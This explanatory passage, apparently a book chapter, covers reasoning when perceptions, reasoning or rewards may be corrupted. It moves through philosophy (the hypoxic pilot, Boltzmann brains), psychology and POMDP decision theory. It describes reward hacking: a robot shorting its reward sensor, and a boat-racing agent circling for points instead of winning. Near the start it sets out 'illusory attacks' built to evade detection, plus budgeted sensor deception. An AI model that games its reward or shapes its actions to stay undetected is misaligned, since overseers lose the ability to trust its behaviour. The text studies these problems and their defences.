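Early studies of attacks on learned control programs often examined how much harm false observations could do, without considering whether anyone would notice them. In a paper first released in 2022, Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues argued that real attackers also want to avoid detection, because an alarm might lead to stronger security. They proposed *illusory attacks*, which limit how different the agent's whole history of observations and actions looks from a normal one. They measured this difference with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio between the two cases. These attacks were significantly harder to detect with automated detectors than earlier ones, and a small study suggested that they were also harder for people to notice.

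For any test of the same history, the detection rate can exceed the false alarm rate by at most the square root of half this divergence. If the divergence is 0.02, a test with a 1% false alarm rate can catch no more than 11% of attacks. If the divergence is zero, no test does better than chance, as with the sensor fault in the previous section that looked exactly like a real change.

An attack with zero divergence can still be harmful. Suppose a robot must fetch a box that is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the attacker always shows it on the wrong side. The robot sees "left" half the time and "right" half the time, as it would without the attack, but it goes the wrong way on every trip. It can detect the attack only from an observation the attacker doesn't control, such as finding no box when it reaches out.

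Other deceivers have a limited budget. *Optimal sensor deception in stochastic environments with partial observability* (Rahmani, Ghosh and Hasnayeen, 2025) studies how to lead a robot to a decoy instead of its goal. In its example, an intruding robot navigates by six coloured beacons, and the defenders can change the colours before it arrives. Each change uses up part of their budget. The defenders know the robot's rule for choosing actions, so they can calculate how likely it is to end at the decoy under any set of changes, and look for the best set within their budget.

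A deceiver who chooses beacons one at a time by their effect can get a poor result. Suppose the deceiver has a budget of 5 units, and changing beacons A, B and C uses 3, 2 and 4 units and adds 20, 15 and 25 percentage points to the robot's chance of reaching the decoy. Choosing C first adds 25 points but leaves too little budget for A or B, which together would add 35. Rahmani and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. This gives the robot little protection, because a deceiver may face a small case or settle for a fairly good plan.

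The robot in this study follows a fixed rule and never checks whether the beacons are accurate. The deceiver's only limit is the budget, so the results don't show how well the same plan would work against a robot that compared the beacons with its own record of how far it had travelled. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the method could also help defenders find weak points in their own sensor networks. A defender could calculate which beacons a deceiver would most want to change, and protect those first.

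## When the error may be in the agent's own perception or reasoning

A nurse who doubts her own judgment can't just stop using it, the way a clinic can stop using a suspect thermometer. If she has been awake for 36 hours, she may misread the display and then misread it again when she checks. She also has to use the same tired brain to judge whether she is too tired to be reliable.

### A pilot who may be short of oxygen

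A pilot in a small, unpressurised plane wonders whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Her gauges and maps let her answer this with 99% certainty if she does the sums correctly. She concludes that she has enough, and her evidence does support this. Then she notices that she is high enough to risk hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that can impair people's reasoning while they still feel clear-headed. She knows that pilots who do such sums at this altitude get them right only half the time.

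Elga discusses a case like this in *Lucky to be rational* (2008), and Schoenfield uses the version with the 50% rate. The rate is part of the thought experiment and shouldn't be taken as a fact about flying. In *Flight performance during exposure to acute hypobaric hypoxia*, Steinman, van den Oord and colleagues found no decisive evidence that pilots flew worse at simulated altitudes of 3,048 and 4,572 metres, though performance varied widely between pilots and their alertness gradually fell.

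Philosophers call the news about the altitude *higher-order evidence*, evidence about how well someone has reasoned from the rest of their evidence. It resembles undercutting evidence, such as learning that a red lamp is shining on a wall that looks red. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence*, someone who learns about the lamp can still see that their earlier reasoning was sound, while the pilot has to doubt that hers was. If she had reached the opposite conclusion, the news about the altitude would have cast doubt on that too.

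The same facts can give one thinker reason to doubt a conclusion while another can remain confident in it. *Higher-Order Evidence* (Christensen, 2010) describes someone who drinks a coffee and then solves a logic puzzle. From the premises that all bulls are fierce and that Ferdinand is not a fierce bull, the drinker concludes that Ferdinand is not a bull. The experimenters then reveal that the coffee contained a drug that makes 80% of people get such puzzles wrong almost every time, without noticing anything odd. If the other 20% always get them right, the drinker's confidence in the answer should fall to about 20%. A friend who had no coffee can know all about the drug and still be certain of the same answer.

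### Matching confidence to the success rate

Elga and Christensen think evidence of this kind should lower a person's confidence. Elga adds that the pilot should be less confident even if her sums are flawless, because she has evidence that she may have reasoned in ways she would herself reject. For disagreements between people, he proposed in 2007 that someone's confidence in their answer should equal the chance they would have given themselves of being right before thinking the question through. Applying this rule to the pilot gives a confidence of 50%.

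That figure assumes that she had no other information about her fuel. If she gets such sums right half the time whether or not there is enough fuel, her conclusion has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the confidence she had before doing the sum. If the flight plan had already made enough fuel 90% likely, she should return to 90%. If she had no flight plan but only a 40% chance of being impaired, and she gets such sums right 99% of the time when unimpaired, her confidence should be 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.99, or about 79%.

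To get there, she has to set her calculation aside. Otherwise she could argue that the evidence shows she has enough fuel, that she concluded this, and that the altitude therefore can't have affected her. A pilot who had miscalculated could make the same argument just as confidently.

The difficulty is that the gauges and maps in front of her still support her conclusion. The Ferdinand case is worse because the answer follows logically from the puzzle, so lowering confidence in it means doubting something the evidence guarantees. Christensen accepts this consequence. He imagines a perfect reasoner who gets strong but misleading evidence that she has taken such a drug, and he thinks she too should lower her confidence, even though her beliefs will then fit the logic less well.

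Another objection concerns doubts about the rule itself. Suppose the pilot suspects that "lower your confidence when you may be impaired" came from muddled thinking. The rule then seems to require her to trust it less. But if she abandons it, she loses her reason for distrusting it, so she should adopt it again, and the cycle repeats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two responses. Elga later proposed exempting such basic rules from this kind of doubt, while Christensen holds that people should follow the rule even when they have reason to doubt it. In the original case, Elga avoids the problem by assuming that hypoxia doesn't interfere with the pilot's reasoning about hypoxia.

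### Following the reasons if they are good

On another view, a pilot who calculated correctly should stay confident, and only one who miscalculated should change her mind. Titelbaum's *Rationality's Fixed Point* defends the thesis that a mistake about what rationality requires is a failure of rationality. According to its abstract, one consequence is that someone who has drawn the correct conclusion from their evidence should keep it even when equally capable people disagree.

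Brian Weatherson separates what the pilot should believe about her fuel from what she should believe about her own reasoning, two questions that Titelbaum keeps together. On Weatherson's view, she should remain confident that she has enough fuel, because the gauges and maps support that, but the news about the altitude should make her doubt that they do. This view has the advantage of using all her evidence, but it leaves her thinking "I have enough fuel, but my evidence probably doesn't show that", a combination philosophers call *epistemic akrasia*. Titelbaum argues from the principle that rationality forbids this combination. Skipper, in *Reconciling Enkrasia and Higher-Order Defeat*, accepts that people shouldn't have such beliefs but denies that Titelbaum's conclusion follows.

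Sophie Horowitz objected that Weatherson's kind of view would let the pilot prove her own reliability. Suppose she does ten such sums at altitude, believes each answer, and marks all ten correct without anyone checking them. Someone who is right half the time would get all ten right once in 1,024 attempts, while someone who is right 99% of the time would do so in about 90% of attempts. On this view, if the pilot began with a 1% probability of being immune to hypoxia, she should now raise it to about 90%.

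The view that she should stay confident has a more practical problem. Suppose a thousand pilots at this altitude have all concluded that they have enough fuel, and half of them are wrong. Each finds her own sums convincing, so if they all resolve to keep their conclusion if their reasoning is good, all thousand will fly on and five hundred will run out of fuel.

A defender can reply that a standard for judging reasoning doesn't have to be one that an impaired person can apply. That reply is fair if the question is what the pilot's evidence supports, which is still disputed. But she also has to decide whether to keep flying, and for that she needs a rule that works when she can't tell which group she is in, such as lowering her confidence to the success rate.

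### How people separate perception from imagination

The pilot's altimeter warns her, but errors in perception often come without such a warning. The brain has to distinguish external signals from those it generates itself.

In 1910, Mary Cheves West Perky asked people to imagine objects on a wall while she secretly projected faint pictures of the same objects onto it. None noticed the pictures. Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, ran a much larger version online. They asked people to imagine a striped patch tilted left or right while looking at flickering visual noise, and to rate how vivid it was from 1 to 5. On the tenth and last trial, a faint real patch gradually appeared, tilted either the same way as the imagined one or at right angles to it. Participants then reported whether a real patch had been on the screen. Each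 person did only one such trial, because people who know that a patch may be real start looking for it.

People were more likely to judge a real patch real when it matched the one they were imagining. Of the 272 people in the analysis, 41% of those with a matching patch judged it real, against 25% of the others. This conflicts with Perky's result, which suggests that the brain discounts whatever it is trying to imagine and that people would therefore miss a matching patch more often. In the matching group, those who judged the patch real also rated their imagery as more vivid (3.12 on average, against 2.16). In another experiment, with 339 people and no real patch, those who wrongly reported one also rated their imagery as more vivid (2.8 against 2.29).

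Dijkstra and Fleming explain this with a simple model in which the brain adds the imagined and perceived signals and judges the result to be real if it passes a threshold, which was 2.5 in their simulations. If a person's imagery has a strength of 1.8 and a faint patch adds 1, the total is 2.8 and the person reports a real patch. Someone with imagery of 1.2 would miss the same patch, and someone with imagery of 2.8 would report a patch even with nothing on the screen.

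As with any detector, raising the threshold means fewer false alarms but more misses. The threshold may also depend on what people expect. Dijkstra and Fleming suggest that Perky's participants, who rarely saw projected images, had little reason to think that anything on the wall could be real. The results call for some caution because the researchers excluded 128 of the 400 people in the first experiment, mostly because they couldn't tell the two tilts apart well enough or had reported the wrong one.

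An agent may not be able to catch such mistakes by noticing when it feels unsure. *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality* (Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming, 2024) tested this with 102 people and then another 111. Imagining the patch they were looking for made people more inclined to report one. If they had been aware of this at the time, they should have been less confident in those reports, but their confidence didn't fall, and in the second group it rose slightly. Some of the standard statistical tests were inconclusive, though the fuller model suggested that both groups lacked this awareness.

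Yet when the researchers asked the second group afterwards how imagining the patch had affected them, people correctly said it had made them more likely to report one. They knew about the error in general but couldn't detect it in a particular judgment. Similarly, the pilot can rely on what she knows about how altitude affects pilots, but not on her feeling of clarity.

The brain has to weigh several imperfect cues to tell imagination from perception. Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026), in *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*, explain that the brain seems to imagine things with the same system it uses to perceive them, which saves it from learning everything twice. Imagined scenes usually have less detail, but some tasks require detailed imagining. People usually control what they imagine, but images also come to mind uninvited, and people direct their perception too when they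 pay attention. Nakamura and Lau (2025), in *Perceptual metacognition beyond confidence*, summarise brain-scanning work in which judgments about what was real or imagined depended on signals in the fusiform gyrus, an area involved in vision, that higher brain regions monitor.

### Whether a strange experience is enough to explain a delusion

People with the Capgras delusion believe an identical-looking impostor has replaced someone close to them, often their spouse. A common explanation starts with damage that stops the familiar face from producing its usual emotional response. The psychologist Brendan Maher thought a strange experience could explain a delusion by itself, because a person might reason normally about the experience and still reach a bizarre conclusion.

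Coltheart, Menzies and Sutton (2009), in *Abductive inference and delusional belief*, disagree, because some people lack the same response but have no delusion. They conclude that people with the delusion must also have an impairment in how they evaluate beliefs. They still consider the initial inference that someone is an impostor a reasonable use of Bayes' rule, and think the person goes wrong by failing to give up the idea when other evidence counts against it.

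McKay (2012), in *Delusional Inference*, places the fault earlier, when the person forms the belief. He argues that they depart from Bayes' rule through a bias towards "explanatory adequacy", which means they give too much weight to how well an explanation fits the experience and too little to how plausible it was beforehand.

Suppose a man feels nothing when he sees his wife. To use invented numbers, this would happen one time in a thousand if nothing were wrong, but 90% of the time if either she were an impostor or his brain were damaged.

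| Explanation | Prior | After one meeting | After three meetings | One meeting, ignoring the priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| His wife, and all is well | 0.9999 | 92% | under 0.01% | 0.1% |
| An impostor | 0.000001 | 0.1% | 1% | 50% |
| His wife, but his brain is damaged | 0.0001 | 8% | 99% | 50% |

If chance would produce each meeting's result independently, three meetings are enough to show that something is wrong. By Bayes' rule with these priors, brain damage is then 100 times as likely as an impostor, so a man who has thought of brain damage will take the impostor idea seriously only if he ignores the priors. But if damage to his own brain never occurs to him, he can apply Bayes' rule correctly and still conclude that there is an impostor. One meeting would make an impostor about 0.1% likely, but three would make it more than 99% likely. If the prior probability of an impostor were 1%,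 a single meeting would make it about 90% likely.

The case for McKay's account of how the belief begins is therefore strongest if the person has considered brain damage and dismissed it. Someone who never thinks of it could arrive at the impostor belief by updating correctly, as Coltheart and colleagues suppose. McKay's account does avoid an awkward feature of theirs, which is that the person responds readily to the missing feeling but hardly at all to later evidence. However, invented priors can't show what happens in patients' brains. It is also unclear what the patients are explaining. Young, in *Amending the revisionist model*, argues against Coltheart and colleagues that the unconscious signal isn't enough and the conscious experience of something odd is still part of the explanation.

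### Theories that undermine their own evidence

An agent can only get evidence that its faculties are unreliable through those same faculties, but the evidence can still be good. Suppose the pilot starts with a 10% probability that she is dangerously high, and then reads her altimeter as showing that she is. If she is high, she will read it correctly only half the time. If she is at a safe height, she will misread it as high one time in a thousand. The probability that she is high rises to 0.05/0.0509, or about 98%. The reading suggests that she is bad at reading altimeters, but it is still good evidence because she would hardly ever get it at a safe height.

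Elga describes a stranger case in which the doubt is also stable. Someone learns that a coin was tossed while they slept, and that if it landed tails, their brain is now in a vat, receiving exactly the experiences they would have had anyway. Elga thinks they should be seriously uncertain whether they are in the vat. The news about the coin is accurate either way, so taking that possibility seriously doesn't undermine their reason for doing so.

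A *Boltzmann brain* is an observer that forms by chance from the random motion of particles, with false memories. This is extremely improbable at any one time and place, but some cosmological theories describe a universe that lasts forever, where such accidents keep happening. Boltzmann brains would then vastly outnumber ordinary observers, even among observers whose experiences match ours exactly.

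The physicist Sean Carroll, in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (2017), argues that nobody can be justified in believing such a theory, even if it is true. A cosmologist accepts the theory because of what telescopes and experiments seem to show. But if the theory is true, someone with the cosmologist's memories is almost certainly a Boltzmann brain, whose memories of telescopes have no connection with any telescope. The cosmologist would then have no reason to accept the theory. Carroll calls such theories "cognitively unstable" and thinks we should reject them. He doesn't claim that observations rule out Boltzmann brains, since those brains would seem to observe the same things.

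Sinan Dogramaci, in *Does My Total Evidence Support That I'm a Boltzmann Brain?* (2020), resists an earlier step, the statistical inference from "most observers with experiences like mine are Boltzmann brains" to "I am probably one". He argues that the duty to use all one's evidence blocks it. Most birds can fly, but that is no reason to think a particular bird can fly if we know it is a penguin. A cosmologist who relies on scientific evidence to show that Boltzmann brains exist should perhaps also count what the same evidence shows about humans, including how they came to exist. A sceptic will answer that a Boltzmann brain would also seem to itself to have that evidence.

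Carroll's argument is about justification, so it also can't show that the universe contains few Boltzmann brains. Undermining comes in degrees, a point the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes about people who get reason to doubt all of their reasoning at once. Some philosophers say this can't happen because no response would be stable, but then it is hard to say what happens in cases just short of it. Similarly, if a theory implied that one in ten observers like us was an illusion, its support would be weaker but still there. Carroll's argument doesn't settle how high that proportion must be before the theory loses its support, but this matters little for theories in which nearly all such observers are Boltzmann brains.

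### Checks that an internal error would not pass

A Boltzmann brain could do little to check its perception or reasoning, because its notes and colleagues would be as unreal as its telescopes. The pilot's possible error is more limited, so she can look for a check whose result doesn't depend on her reasoning at altitude.

A written record guards against errors of memory, but a person copying figures from gauges by hand may misread them or write them down wrongly. A photograph of the gauges guards against those errors too. Neither kind of record corrects a bad calculation, but both let someone else find the mistake later.

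The pilot can have someone else do the sum now. If she radios the gauge readings to a colleague on the ground who is right 99% of the time, and the colleague also finds that she has enough fuel, her confidence can rise from 50% to 99%. A co-pilot in the same cabin is much less useful for this because the thin air affects them both. If the co-pilot's yes-or-no answers are also right only half the time, their agreement shouldn't raise her confidence. The co-pilot may still help her notice the danger by showing symptoms. The pilots' association AOPA advises watching the others in the cockpit for them, and describes a trainee in an altitude chamber whose hands began to tremble, which could have warned the rest that they were at risk too.

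The pilot can also use her own judgment from before the climb. On the ground she might write that the tanks should hold 300 litres after two hours, and that she will turn back if they hold less than 270. At altitude she only has to compare two numbers, and she can't adjust the standard to suit a conclusion she has already reached. She could also take ten sums with her and have a colleague on the ground mark her answers by radio. If hypoxia had reduced her to guessing between two answers, she would get all ten right less than once in a thousand attempts. She shouldn't mark them herself, for the reason Horowitz gave.

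Finally, she can remove the suspected cause and start again. She can put on an oxygen mask or descend, since AOPA reports that the body adapts fairly well up to 10,000 or 12,000 feet. Once she has recovered, she can redo the calculation from the gauges without looking at her earlier working. Christensen describes a doctor who learns that he has been awake for 36 hours and lowers his confidence in a diagnosis until he has carefully rechecked it. The doctor would do better to recheck it after some sleep. If the pilot's new answer differs from the old one, she should trust the new one. She should also recheck anything else she worked out at altitude, including her course.

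## Deciding what to do while the explanation is uncertain

An agent often has to act before it knows why a surprising report arrived. The clinic's staff have to decide what to do with the vaccines while real warming is 56.5% likely, a fault 28%, tampering 14% and internal error 1%. The pilot can redo her fuel calculation after she descends, but only if she has enough fuel for the time it takes.

### The probability at which to act

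Suppose moving the vaccines costs 50, whatever caused the reading, and ignoring real warming costs 1,000 because the vaccines spoil. If p is the probability of real warming, ignoring the alarm has an expected cost of 1,000p. Moving is cheaper when:

1,000p > 50, or p > 5%

This 5% is an *action threshold*, the probability above which the agent should respond to an explanation. At 56.5%, ignoring the alarm leads to an average loss of 565, so moving is far better.

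Moving the vaccines would still be better if the clinic learned that this model of probe often fails by showing 25 °C. A fault would then be 80% likely and real warming only 16%, but ignoring the alarm would cost 160 on average, over three times as much as moving. Staff who treated the most probable explanation as certain would order a new probe and lose the vaccines about one time in six.

### Whether to check first

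The staff can also check the store before they decide. Suppose a perfect check costs 1 and takes no time. They pay for the check every time, but for the move only if the store is warm:

1 + 0.565 × 50 = 29.25

This is 20.75 less than moving at once. *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* (2024) defines the *value of information* as the expected result of gathering information minus that of the best alternative. If this value is positive, the agent should gather the information.

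Now suppose the check takes long enough that the vaccines spoil in 5% of cases of real warming. This adds 0.565 × 0.05 × 1,000, or about 28, to the average cost of checking. The total is then about 57.5, so moving the vaccines at once is better. Checking is worthwhile only if the delay ruins the vaccines in less than about 3.7% of cases of real warming.

Doctors face the same choice when they can treat a patient, order a test or do neither. Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds for it in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). Below the "testing" threshold, the disease is too improbable to justify even a test. Above the "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. For the clinic, the probabilities of real warming work out as follows:

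| Best action | Instant check | Check whose delay spoils the vaccines in 5% of real cases |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the alarm | below 0.11% | below 0.11% |
| Check first | 0.11% to 98% | 0.11% to 49% |
| Move at once | above 98% | above 49% |

Real checks make mistakes, and a check is worth something only if its result could change what the agent does. Feeling the bottle of water gives the right answer 98% of the time. If the bottle is cold, the probability of real warming falls to about 3%, which is below the 5% threshold, so the staff can leave the vaccines where they are. If this check is instant and costs 1, the average total cost is about 40, still less than the cost of moving the vaccines at once. But a check that is right only 80% of the time is useless, even if it is free, because real warming would still be about 25% likely after a "cold" result and the staff would move the vaccines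 whatever the check showed.

That changes if the check gives a number instead of a yes or no. Suppose the 80% check is a cheap hand-held thermometer with normally distributed errors, and the staff have been counting every reading above the midpoint as warm. If they use the number itself, the coldest 14% or so of the readings from a cold store are convincing enough to justify leaving the vaccines. The thermometer is then worth about 1.5 per alarm, before subtracting its cost. Mungan argues in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that the standard threshold model leaves out this benefit because it treats every test as having fixed error rates, and so recommends too little testing.

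### When someone wants the vaccines moved

So far, moving has cost 50 under every explanation. But if a thief tampered with the display, moving the vaccines may be what the thief wants. Suppose it would lose the clinic a further 2,000. The expected cost of moving at once is then:

50 + 0.141 × 2,000 ≈ 332

Checking still costs about 57.5, even with the harmful delay, so it is the best choice again. This assumes that the thief can't alter the check.

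If they only vaguely suspect tampering, they should give it a probability of about 0.3%, as explained earlier, which makes real warming about 66% likely. The expected loss is then about 57 if they move the vaccines immediately and about 67 if they check first, so they should move them immediately.

A deceiver chooses a report to produce a particular response, so an agent that suspects deception will underestimate the danger if it revises only its probabilities and not its estimates of how much harm each response could do.

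### The Tiger problem

A *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, extends these calculations to a series of decisions. The world is in some *state* that the agent can't see directly. Each action brings a reward or a penalty, may change the state, and gives the agent an observation whose probability depends on the state. The agent keeps a probability for each possible state, updates these by Bayes' rule, and chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward. It needs no special rule for gathering information, because that total includes the rewards of later actions that the information improves.

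Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) illustrate this with the Tiger problem. A tiger is behind one of two doors and a prize is behind the other. The agent receives a reward of 10 for opening the prize door and −100 for opening the tiger's door. It can also listen, which has a reward of −1 and gives the tiger's position correctly 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, a new game begins with the tiger behind a random door.

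If the agent is right with probability p, opening a door is worth 10p − 100(1 − p) on average. With only one action left, opening is better than listening when p is above 90%. Hearing the tiger once raises p only to 85%. When many games lie ahead, the best plan is to keep listening until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other, which raises p to 97%. If its hearing were right only 65% of the time, it should wait for a lead of five. *Convex Is Back* (2025) points out that in long games the threshold also depends on how accurate the agent's hearing is.

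Now suppose that something may invert what the agent hears, so that "left" becomes "right". If this happens to each reading independently with probability 0.2, the agent's accuracy is 0.85 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.2, or 71%. It has to listen more, but it can become as confident as it likes. If instead there is a 20% chance that something inverts every reading and an 80% chance that nothing does, listening soon stops helping:

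| Lead for one side | Normal hearing | Each reading inverted independently | All inverted or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 71% | 71% |
| 2 | 97% | 86% | 78% |
| 3 | 99.5% | 94% | 79.7% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 97% | 79.9% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 80% |

In the last column, the hidden state includes both the tiger's position and whether the agent's hearing is normal or inverted. A long run of "left" is equally likely if the tiger is on the left and the hearing is normal, or if the tiger is on the right and the hearing is inverted. The odds between these two explanations therefore stay at 4 to 1, where they started, and the agent's confidence can never pass 80%.

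At 80%, opening a door loses 12 on average. It may still be a good idea, because it tests the agent's hearing in a way that listening can't. Suppose the condition of its hearing stays the same from game to game, and the agent opens a door once it has a lead of three. It loses about 17 on average, including the listening. But if it meets the tiger, the probability that its hearing is inverted rises from 20% to about 98%, and it can then reverse whatever it hears. The agent gains about 4 on average in each later game, so it recovers the loss in a little over four games.

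The 20% figure was an assumption, and an agent may have to learn how accurate its observations are. Ross, Chaib-draa and Pineau (2007), in *Bayes-Adaptive POMDPs*, developed a model for planning and learning at the same time. The model treats the unknown accuracy as part of the hidden state, as the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains. What the agent can learn depends on what it considered possible at the start. *Monte Carlo Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2012) tests the Tiger problem with a prior whose average error rate is 37.5%. This prior gives a probability of about 23% that the agent's hearing is wrong more often than right. *Posterior Sampling-based Online Learning for Episodic POMDPs* (2023) limits the error rate to at most 50%, so its agent could never conclude that its hearing is wrong more often than right.

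Zhang and Zhu (2020), in *Deceptive Kernel Function on Observations of Discrete POMDP*, measured what happens to an agent that doesn't consider whether its observations are corrupted. The agent updated its beliefs as though its hearing were right 85% of the time, while they changed the real accuracy. In their version, the penalty for opening the tiger's door was only 20, so the agent usually opened a door after listening once.

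| Real accuracy | Right door, out of 1,000 | Wrong door | No decision | Average times it listened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 895 | 105 | 0 | 1.33 |
| 60% | 623 | 376 | 1 | 1.42 |
| 50% | 488 | 479 | 33 | 5.20 |
| 0% | 0 | 999 | 1 | 1.28 |

Random readings kept contradicting each other, so the agent listened about four times as often as usual, and someone watching it could have noticed a problem. With fully inverted readings, the agent listened about as much as it did with normal hearing and then opened the wrong door almost every time. An agent that looks for corruption only when its observations conflict would miss the inverted readings, which were the worst case in the table.

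### Rewards that may be false

Opening a door helps the agent in the Tiger problem because the prize and the tiger are real results that nothing can invert. Many artificial agents lack that advantage. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns from numerical rewards for what it does, and these rewards are reports too. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents whose observed reward can differ from the true one. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum. In another, a program playing a boat-racing game learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same targets, which got it a high score but lost it every race.

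Everitt and colleagues proved that an agent can't detect such corruption from the rewards alone unless it can assume something about how the rewards are corrupted. Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 when it bakes cakes. These rewards might be accurate, or the true rewards might be the other way round and the sensor might be inverting them. The robot would observe the same thing in both cases, however long it experimented.

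If the robot spends a share x of its time in the shower, its true average reward is x in the first world and 1 − x in the second. The best possible average in either world is 1. The robot's *regret*, its shortfall from that best average, is therefore 1 − x in the first world and x in the second, so its worst-case regret is at least 0.5 whatever x is. The general theorem covers any finite set of states. If every true reward and every form of corruption is possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

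A robot could still start out believing that accurate rewards are more likely, and act on that belief. But experience would never change those odds, as with the tiger behind the two doors.

Ruling out most forms of corruption isn't enough by itself to prevent large losses. Everitt and colleagues compared an agent that tries to collect as much observed reward as possible with one that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward. Even when no more than two states were corrupt, the agents could move freely, and high true rewards were common, both agents could do almost as badly as possible. With ten states that might be corrupt, each could lose 0.9 of a possible 1 at every step. This happens because each agent settles on whichever state looks best to it, and in one of the possible worlds that state is corrupt.

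### What richer data change

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent learns a state's reward only while it is in that state, so nothing contradicts what the robot's sensor reports in the shower. The robot could instead ask a person in the kitchen whether showering is useful. Everitt and colleagues call this *decoupled* feedback, because the agent can learn about one state while it is in another.

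The smallest example has two states, A and B, and corruption can affect what the agent observes in at most one of them. Suppose the agent sees a reward of 0 for A while in A, and 1 for B while in B. The true rewards could be 0 and 1, but they could also be 0 and 0, or 1 and 1, because either observation might be false. If the agent can see both rewards from both states, and gets 0 for A and 1 for B each time, the true rewards must be 0 and 1, because any other answer would require corruption in both states.

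If at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn a state's true reward by observing it from one state known to be safe, or from more than 2q states. In the second case, at most q observations can be wrong, so the majority are correct. The median of 2f + 1 thermometers is reliable even if f of them are faulty for the same reason.

This works for sensor errors that depend on where the agent is. It doesn't help if the person in the kitchen is mistaken about showers, because the robot would hear the same wrong answer from every room. Everitt and colleagues also assumed that the corruption stays the same over time and that the agent always knows which state it is in.

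Later work addresses the second assumption for one kind of corruption. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) studies a standard learning algorithm when an adversary can replace a fraction of the rewards with any values. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) lets the adversary falsify the agent's next state as well. In both papers, the adversary can replace only a randomly selected subset of reports, so most reports about any state stay true and the agent can learn from their overall pattern. A shower that gives a false reward every time would break that condition.

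*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) shows that training can tolerate some random errors in its feedback. It considers training in which an automatic checker marks a group of answers, and with probability p all the marks in the group are reversed. In the simplest case, this reverses the direction in which training pushes the model, so the average push is 1 − 2p times the correct one. With p = 0.2, the average push is 60% as strong but still in the right direction, and with p = 0.5 it is zero. According to the paper, this result depends on the particular corruption rule and doesn't hold for faulty checkers in general.

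Even if the data are rich enough, the agent has to use them properly. Nik Khah (2026), in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, showed language models a log from a game with two options, one of which paid a point. Partway through, the payouts might have swapped, or the scorekeeper might have begun to report the opposite of every result. Either change would produce the same log, as in Everitt's proof. Nik Khah then added one independently verified result, which was enough to determine which change had happened.

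The largest model, Qwen2.5-72B, identified the lying scorekeeper every time, but it also identified an honest scorekeeper as lying in 38% of cases where nothing had changed. Even when the two Qwen models correctly identified a scorekeeper as lying, they accepted its reports about a new pair of options more than 80% of the time. These are older models, and they had to answer with a single letter and no written reasoning, so the error rates may not apply to current systems. The experiment does show that even when a verified record is sufficient for the right conclusion, a model may not reach that conclusion or take the right action.

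### Planning for the average or for the worst case

All the vaccine calculations used expected cost, which depends on the probabilities. *Worst-case planning* ignores the probabilities and chooses the action whose worst result is least bad. Suppose that, at a cost of 70, the clinic can also move the vaccines to a locked refrigerator in the same room, which protects them from both warming and theft. The table assumes that checking causes the harmful delay.

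| Action | Real warming | Fault or internal error | Tampering | Expected cost | Worst cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the alarm | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 565 | 1,000 |
| Move at once | 50 | 50 | 2,050 | 332 | 2,050 |
| Check first | 101 | 1 | 1 | 57.5 | 101 |
| Use the locked refrigerator | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

Checking has a lower expected cost than using the locked refrigerator but a higher worst-case cost. Using the locked refrigerator costs the clinic an extra 12.5 per alarm on average, but it limits the worst case without the clinic needing to know how likely each explanation is. If the probability of real warming were above 69%, checking would cost more on average than the refrigerator's 70, and a clinic that trusted the 56.5% figure would have chosen wrongly.

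Worst-case planning is wasteful when the danger is remote. If the probability of real warming were one in a million, ignoring the alarm would cost 0.001 on average, but worst-case planning would still cost the clinic 70 per alarm. The choice also depends on which possibilities the planner includes. If the planner considers that the locked refrigerator might break down too, the worst cost of using it rises above 1,000, and checking becomes the better choice under this method, however unlikely the breakdown is. The 101 for checking under real warming is an average that includes a 5% chance of losing the vaccines. A strict worst-case planner would use 1,051 instead.

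Minimizing worst-case regret, the measure that Everitt and colleagues use, is often less extreme. If the store has warmed, the best action costs 50, so checking has a regret of 51. If it hasn't, the best action is to do nothing, and the locked refrigerator has a regret of 70. Under this standard, as under expected cost, the clinic should check first.

Kaelbling and colleagues describe a similar division among planning programs. Some prepare for every possible outcome to guarantee that the plan reaches its goal, but they have no information about which outcomes are likely. Others use probabilities and can accept a plan that will probably succeed when no plan is certain to. These programs need to have the probabilities, and finding the best plan for a POMDP can take a lot of computation.

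Everitt and colleagues examine a compromise for agents that can't get richer data. A *quantilising* agent chooses at random among states whose observed reward is above some threshold, rather than going to the one with the highest. If corrupt states are rare and good ones common, the random choice will probably be a good one. When at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, and the agent can stay in any state it chooses, its worst-case regret is about 0.06 per step.

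One test of this used a small grid with one corrupt square, which showed a reward of 1 but was really worth 0, and up to four good squares worth 0.9 each. A standard learning agent spent nearly all its time on the corrupt square. With four good squares, it earned a true reward of about 0.01 per step, compared with 0.77 for a quantilising agent with a threshold of 0.8, though the quantiliser's results varied widely between runs. With one good square, the same quantiliser earned 0.05, and lowering its threshold to 0.2 raised this to 0.38.

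The quantiliser also gets less reward than it could when nothing is corrupt, because it often doesn't choose the best state. In the boat race, that loss would be worth accepting. Circling in the lagoon scored only about 20% more than winning, so an agent that accepted a score 20% lower could choose among many ways of finishing the race.

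## Extraordinary claims with enormous stakes

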